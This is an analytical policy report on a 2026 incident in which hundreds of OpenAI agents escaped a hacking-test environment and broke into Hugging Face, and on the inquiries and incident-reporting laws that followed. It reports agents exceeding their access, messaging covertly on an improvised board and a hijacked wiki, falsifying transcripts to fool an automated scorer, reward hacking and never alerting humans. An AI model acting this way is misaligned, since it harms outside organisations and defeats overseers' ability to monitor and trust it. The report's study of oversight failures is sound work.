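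OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Hundreds of agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials, some internal data and private code. Nobody had told them to do this. They were looking for a way to pass the test, which included tasks that could not be solved as instructed. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customers' data.

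### The order of disclosure

Hugging Face made the breach public on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in their own research systems. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found traces of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. This chronology comes from OpenAI's August technical report. A legal duty to report the breach could not have revealed it sooner, because for a week OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

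Hugging Face had evidence of what had happened on its servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning. Hugging Face published its own technical account in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who worked on the account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. Hugging Face had described a single agent, but there turned out to be about 700.

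OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken in to get the answers to the test. The outside researchers later concluded that the agents had done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe, only a small number of cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services.

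By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 third parties about "misaligned activity" by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Some of those cases may have been minor, since OpenAI also notified organisations whose websites its models might have disrupted. But the cases also included unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

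Agents had taken over Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to researchers quoted in a Reuters story of 16 September, published by CNA as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). In its August report, OpenAI had mentioned agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but said it had no evidence connecting this to the July breach.

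OpenAI published its first account within a day of linking its agents to the breach, and early accounts of complicated accidents contain mistakes. The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI released a 37-page technical report and the outside researchers released a 91-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That was 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, slightly less time than the NTSB took to publish its preliminary report on the Santa Monica collision.

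### The warning signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI's report contains a damaging chronology of the company's own conduct, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens with it.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent communicating with other agents on an improvised message board and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test and found agents using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

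On 4 July the agents crashed an internal service they had been misusing. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the following day, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the 5 July incident had not known about the message board or how much it mattered, but other staff had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June. The report does not explain why the information did not reach those leaders. An investigator would want to know what the on-call staff understood about the test, whether they had the authority to stop it, and how stopping it would have affected the researchers waiting for results. These questions resemble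 the ones the NTSB asked about Uber's supervisors, and the answers would probably be in messages and interviews rather than in the agents' transcripts.

Even OpenAI's admission differs between two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". In the second wording, OpenAI accepts that somebody ought to have acted.

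OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the breach. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June someone received one and let the test continue. OpenAI has addressed this more directly with a new rule for the most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

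According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of security and, just as much, of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. It found that several kinds of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had reinforced some of them because they earned the model high scores. This may be the most important part of the explanation, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

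*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticized the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's blog post quotes the models at some length. The criticism about employees is harder to answer, because neither the report nor the post quotes anyone explaining why the test continued.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

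The three researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. They set out their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included.

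OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. That left out the agents' first messages to one another in May and the days after 13 July, when they gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The agreement also excluded several subjects:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
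- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had extended
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies.

The researchers could therefore consider whether the test had encouraged the agents to misbehave, but not whether their training had. Both could be true, and each would need a different remedy. A company can quickly remove impossible tasks from a test, but changing what a model has learned may require retraining it.

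OpenAI did not pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which they estimate would otherwise have cost about $400,000. They could describe the scope and terms of their work in public, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the noted gaps concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

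The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. It became six because the first sets of transcripts turned out to be inadequate.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | No confident conclusions; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity |
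| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board; discovery of falsified records |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. That is a sensible way to start, but it can miss anything the searcher does not yet know to look for. For the last visit, OpenAI instead searched for every agent that had used the message board in the relevant period. The researchers then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They succeeded with 99, though for six of those they could not find the exact action that produced the message.

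This check is among the best features of the inquiry. A company that hands over 285 transcripts may sincerely believe that they are complete, and an investigator who reads only the transcripts cannot tell whether they are. Here the researchers could test the transcripts against a second set of records, the messages. However, they could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems and had to rely on the company's word that it had not edited the transcripts.

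They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model to see how it behaved under different conditions. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The company had locked away the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, instead of deleting them, so a later investigator could still run repeated tests that might show what had made the agents more or less likely to attack.

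### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Most of the activity began with tasks that agents could not complete as instructed. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group that none of its models had ever solved. The agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their results.

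Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did so. Some agents wrote that they had no way to report a problem, and others that reporting was not their job.

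Based on these findings, OpenAI could give agents an obvious way to report a problem and let them stop when a task is impossible. It has said it is training models to recognise such tasks and stop safely.

The researchers also found that agents had falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. All the examples the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. Agents had also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success. Judging by their reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely considered deceiving people.

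The motive is reassuring, but an altered record misleads an investigator whatever the reason for it. The researchers could not rule out subtler changes they had not noticed. They discovered the falsification only during the third visit, so an inquiry that ended after the planned two days would have missed it and might have treated every transcript as accurate.

This is less of a problem with embodied AI. Uber's software was not trying to change its log, and Volvo's separate recording provided a partial check on that log. Hugging Face's server records provided a similar check for part of the attack. If an agent harms only the company running it, there may be no such outside evidence.

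### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, or even in six months. The researchers used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and sort the material and suggest passages to read. The copies produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which the researchers could only partly check.

Wijk and colleagues report that the AI made mistakes they did not catch for some time, and they expect that others remain. It often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look more reasonable or more impressive than it was. The researchers thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

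Another difficulty was that the researchers were using GPT-5.6 Sol to help investigate other copies of itself, since it was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

Using another developer's model would have reduced that risk, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided that problem by running a model with downloadable weights on its own premises. Hugging Face had used open models in its own investigation.

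This caution applies more to some findings than to others. The message count came from computer records and simple rules, so it should be fairly reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the figure of 700 attackers by classifying the transcripts. Conclusions about motives and ethical doubts depend even more on its judgement and on the passages it selected for the researchers. Some checks on the data used the same model, including the test to identify who wrote the 100 messages, though OpenAI repeated an earlier version of that test on a larger scale.

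### A good precedent, but only partly independent

The researchers think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. They have a strong case. OpenAI let them read private reasoning that companies normally keep to themselves, answered their questions during an emergency and invited them back twice when they said the data was insufficient. The resulting report embarrassed OpenAI and corrected its first explanation of the attack. No law appears to have required the company to let them in. Adam Raine's parents, by contrast, have had to seek OpenAI's records through a lawsuit.

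Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had not given the outside researchers enough information or resources, and that they had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported the letter and OpenAI's reply that it had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

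Hawley was right about the limits, which the researchers had described themselves. Nothing in their report suggests that they softened their findings to please OpenAI, and taking no payment helped protect them from that suspicion. But OpenAI had a say in the questions, whereas in an NTSB investigation the board decides what to ask. The company also set the dates, supplied the evidence and could remove information from the report.

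Within five weeks of the report, OpenAI had told 100 outside organisations about other activity by its models, which showed a wider pattern that the researchers had agreed not to examine. They had also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, which left nobody outside the company to publicly explain the decision to continue on 27 June.

OpenAI also had outside help from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm that checked key findings. OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist the company's lawyers. Companies often arrange such work through lawyers because they may then be able to keep it confidential in later litigation, which makes it a poor substitute for a public inquiry.

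The firing of three OpenAI safety employees also weakens the precedent. The company had dismissed them by early October over allegations that they had shared confidential information with independent evaluators, Duball reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. One of them confirmed having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood during the review. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The public cannot judge whether that is fair without knowing what they shared, but the firings will probably make other employees more hesitant to help outside investigators.

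An inquiry on these terms provides good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it cannot establish whether OpenAI acted responsibly, and the researchers did not claim that it could.

### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general acted first, when 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman on 3 August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. This is misleading, because the company had been testing the model internally and never planned to offer it to the public.

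The states asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompted models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them responsibly. They also asked it not to punish staff for protected whistleblowing, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the technical reports came out. Alabama Attorney General (2026) said the investigation would examine whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. One of the subpoena's sixteen requests was for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Those people could explain much about the missed warnings. But a government list of their names might discourage others from speaking up, and it fits poorly with the protection that Alabama and the other states had demanded three weeks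 earlier.

California opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face breach and cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models in general, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office wanted to determine whether OpenAI should be held legally accountable.

Delaware's Department of Justice has also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2 November 2026). The state has an unusual connection with OpenAI, whose parent is a Delaware nonprofit and whose restructuring it reviewed for more than a year. In October 2025 the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that she did not object to the restructuring and that the state had secured "action on safety" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings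 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). That history may give Delaware more influence over OpenAI than other states have, but in a thorough inquiry the state would also have to judge its own work by asking whether those safety commitments were good enough.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. According to a person familiar with the matter, cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency planned to make senior executives testify. These demands can lead to a lawsuit, unlike the orders about companion chatbots that the agency sent in 2025 to study the industry.

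Senator Hawley, who chairs the Senate's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, opened his investigation in early September. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce internal communications and technical information and to explain its leaders' decisions. A congressional inquiry does not have to prove that anyone broke the law, so it could address the questions that the outside researchers could not. It is also political, and Hawley had called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" before seeing the documents he asked for.

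The state and FTC inquiries can compel evidence that METR and Redwood could not, such as the messages staff exchanged on 27 June. But consumer protection law is poorly suited to explaining this breach, because the victim was another company and the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Investigators may have to concentrate on what OpenAI told the public about its safety, much as the states suing over ChatGPT have done. A company facing several possible lawsuits also has good reason to let its lawyers answer every question, which makes it less likely to be candid about mistakes.

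By early December 2026, none of these authorities appeared to have published findings or imposed a penalty over the breach. Iowa had gone furthest in court, with an October suit over ChatGPT that includes the claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

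## Reporting laws for AI models

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring AI developers to report serious safety incidents. State officials concluded that the breach did not qualify as one. OpenAI told the European Union's AI regulator about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report incidents such as its AI model hacking another organisation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which describes two cases. After an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox, and later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test,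 and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Who must report what

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. California's law defines these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027.

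The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to do large-scale harm. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants.

| | State laws | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | California: January 2026. New York and Illinois: beginning of 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 |
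| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers, to the state (in California, the Office of Emergency Services) | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority where the incident happened |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident": three categories require actual harm, and one covers a model that deceives its developer | "Serious incident": death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Serious incident", as for Article 55 |
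| Deadline | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois: 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident |
| Content | Date, reason the incident qualifies and a short description; in California, also whether it involved internal use of a model | Under the code, nine kinds of information, seven of them in the initial report | The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later |
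| Confidentiality | California: exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | As for Article 55 |
| Penalty | California: up to $1 million per violation, for the largest developers | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

Article 73 is the closest of these to the rules for cars and medical devices because it covers particular products in use. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. Before telling the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later inquiry into the cause. Replit was under no such restriction when it changed its agent's access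 to databases soon after the 2025 deletion.

But Article 73 will probably have little effect for another year. The EU has delayed its main rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months (Brinsa, 2026, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*), and those rules determine which systems Article 73 covers.

Providers that sign the voluntary code of practice for Article 55 must report much more detail than the state laws require. They must describe any failures of their safeguards and any related patterns they have noticed, including data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must also state what they don't yet know. However, they have to report near misses only in connection with a serious incident.

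Members of the public in California can also report incidents, through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but need not review those from the public. The reporting rules do not require the office to find out what caused an incident. Developers may update a report if they learn more after filing, but they do not have to.

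Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the law is working. NHTSA's published crash reports name the company, but California will publish only anonymised, combined information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

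### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify in California?

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), which tests the definition against the July breach.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. One covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt, so the breach could not qualify under it, whatever the agents had obtained. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, far more harm than the breach caused.

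The agents' escape from their test environment would not qualify on its own under the category for loss of control, which covers only cases that cause death or injury.

The remaining category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

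Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside researchers partly answered that question in August by reporting that agents had falsified records, mainly to fool an automated scorer. The law does not specify whether fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company. It probably should count, because developers rely on software to monitor far more activity than their staff could read.

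The breach arguably also met the condition about testing, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The attack did limited financial damage and injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena considered it far from an event that could kill dozens of people. One could argue that the risk has clearly grown if about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had asked for. But many improvements in a model's abilities could increase the risk of a catastrophe to some extent, and the law gives no way to measure whether an increase is "material".

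On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The evidence of falsified transcripts became public only when the technical reports came out 16 days later. That evidence might have changed his view of the deception, but probably not of the catastrophic risk.

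A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible for ordinary incidents, such as an employee losing a password, but it is a poor reason to exclude this incident, in which the company's own models carried out the attack.

The definition also requires a company to know a lot about an incident before it can tell whether it must report it. NHTSA's crash rules mostly depend on facts that anyone at the scene can see, such as whether an ambulance took someone to hospital. To apply SB 53's deception category, somebody has to read the transcripts, work out what the agents were trying to do and estimate the risk of a future catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so the law should not require a company to have it first.

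Even if the breach had qualified, the mandatory report would have given California only a date, a reason and a short description. The state would not have learned from it that OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after a security alert on 27 June.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being proved right. But SB 1047 would have required annual audits by outsiders, who might have asked about the warning signs whether or not the breach was reportable.

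### Does EU law cover models that are not on the market?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what they have changed since. Companies that supply incomplete information risk a fine, so the office can press for details that California's law does not require.

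Lawyers and policy researchers still disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report. Most of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

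*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the law does require this breach to be reported, but warns that it may not cover future ones. A few of the agents were copies of OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports a duty to report. If that model was already on the market in July, the exemption for unreleased models would not clearly cover the whole event. A company whose unreleased model acted alone would have a much stronger case for not reporting.

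The exemption makes sense for a laboratory experiment that affects nobody else, but much less once a test has damaged another company's systems. Developers also run some of their riskiest tests before release, often on their most capable models and with safeguards switched off. Küsters points out that independent aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. Likewise, the NTSB could investigate the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe even though the car was a test vehicle.

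It is also unclear whether the breach was serious enough. It caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, so Fischer and Presta think it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. But OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

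The EU's definition may fit some chatbot deaths better than it fits the breach. The law firm Freshfields says that under Article 73 a serious incident can lead to a death "directly or indirectly". If the same reading applies to Article 55, a company could have to report a death in Europe like Adam Raine's, which the state laws would almost certainly not require. But the company would first have to accept that its chatbot had probably contributed, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) does not settle how to read Article 55, because it covers only Article 73.

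*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers reach when models escape from tests. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by stating how companies should report incidents that happen before release, as Küsters recommends. If the statement were only guidance, a company could still argue in court that the Act itself did not require a report.

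### The hijacked German wiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. OpenAI also sent the European Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

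Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything in public. If they waited for the researchers to publish before telling the Commission, it would be hard to argue that they met that standard.

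OpenAI could argue that no deadline applied. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the wiki may not have been a serious incident. In that case, OpenAI sent the report to the EU voluntarily. But the agents had found a way to communicate outside the company's systems, and investigators would want to know about that well before it led to an attack.

A reporting duty also takes effect only once somebody notices the incident. California's 15-day reporting period, for example, starts when the developer discovers it. A crash on a public road usually leaves injured people, witnesses or a damaged car. But AI agents posting on an abandoned website may leave no victim to complain, so the developer has to look for such activity.

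OpenAI did not do the same with another incident, "RubyGems", which came to light in September. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but had not received a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Until the Commission or a court settles that, no one can say whether a company that reports one incident and not another has broken the law.

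### Bills in Congress

Members of the US House of Representatives have proposed three bills that bear on such incidents. Only two of them would clearly require reports.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. The secretary would decide which models and companies to cover. Developers would have to report a model that tried to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or gain unauthorised access to a system, even if it harmed nobody. They would not have to report behaviour if it arose only in a test designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would behave in real use. OpenAI could try to use that exception for a hacking test, but it would struggle to show that the test was designed to elicit an attack on Hugging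 Face.

The bill would also require developers to report near misses, but only when a serious danger was reasonably likely to materialise and only luck or someone else's actions prevented it. Developers would not have to report a danger that their own safeguards prevented. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would also leave out cases in which the last of several safeguards barely worked.

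In return, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. It would also bar governments from using the report's contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. The government could still act on a report to prevent a risk to public safety, and anyone could use facts obtained independently. The ban on using the NTSB's reports is narrower and covers only suits for damages. Under Moran's rule, NHTSA could still have acted on Waymo's report from Santa Monica to protect children, but using it to penalise the company would have been much harder.

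Developers that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day. The secretary could issue subpoenas, but only to check whether a company had met its reporting duty. The bill would therefore improve reporting but would not give anyone the NTSB's job of finding causes. Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

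The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors, including members of both parties. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The state laws use the same term, but the bill would count a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified.

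The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. California's motor vehicle regulator used a similar power to suspend Cruise's permits, but it did not have to find such a risk first. As introduced, the bill requires reports to include little more detail than California's law does, and it gives officials no subpoena power to follow up on them. It would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would then have one set of rules, but the state rules would be gone before anyone knew whether the federal system worked.

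Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, took a different approach in the Stop Rogue AI Act, which they introduced on 9 September. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write standards for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who operates them and cutting off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

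The office's summary mentions no duty to report incidents, but reliably identifying agents could still help investigators. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the public waited five days to learn whose agents were responsible. Escaped agents may not identify themselves, so the standards would need to help network owners trace those that don't.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. One of the eleven would require incident reports and outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control.

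### OpenAI's proposal for California

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it.

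The proposed wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents obtained private code and internal data. It might not have covered the German wiki case, where nobody has reported any loss of confidential information. Laws written in response to one accident are often too narrow in this way, and a broader requirement to report unexpected behaviour would be more likely to cover the next one.

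OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow and wrote that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met it, so the proposal does not appear to have changed the law in force.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The four-point plan centres on internal controls and independent audits. Duball called this approach a "self-regulatory framework" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

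The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

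An auditor examining such controls could have helped OpenAI before the breach, when warning signs did not reach the leaders who needed them. But the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as Cruise and GM did with the law firm that investigated Cruise. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the audits. None of the dated commitments requires a company to report problems to the government or to anyone whose systems its agents have entered.

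## Why the two kinds of harm are handled differently

Before 2021, the federal government largely relied on self-driving car companies to volunteer safety information, and the White House accord leaves AI companies in much the same position. Self-driving cars have since gained a crash reporting system that chatbots still lack. The difference might come from the injuries cars cause, how directly they cause them, the laws that apply to them, the permission they need, the evidence they leave, or the history of the agencies that oversee them.

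The table compares eight cases. The years show when Congress passed each safety law.

| Case | Injury | Human decision before the harm | Federal safety law | Permission an authority could withdraw | Evidence outside the company | Who examined the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | Death | Operator could have braked | Vehicles (1966) | Use of Arizona's roads | Volvo's recording, streaming records, police tests | NTSB |
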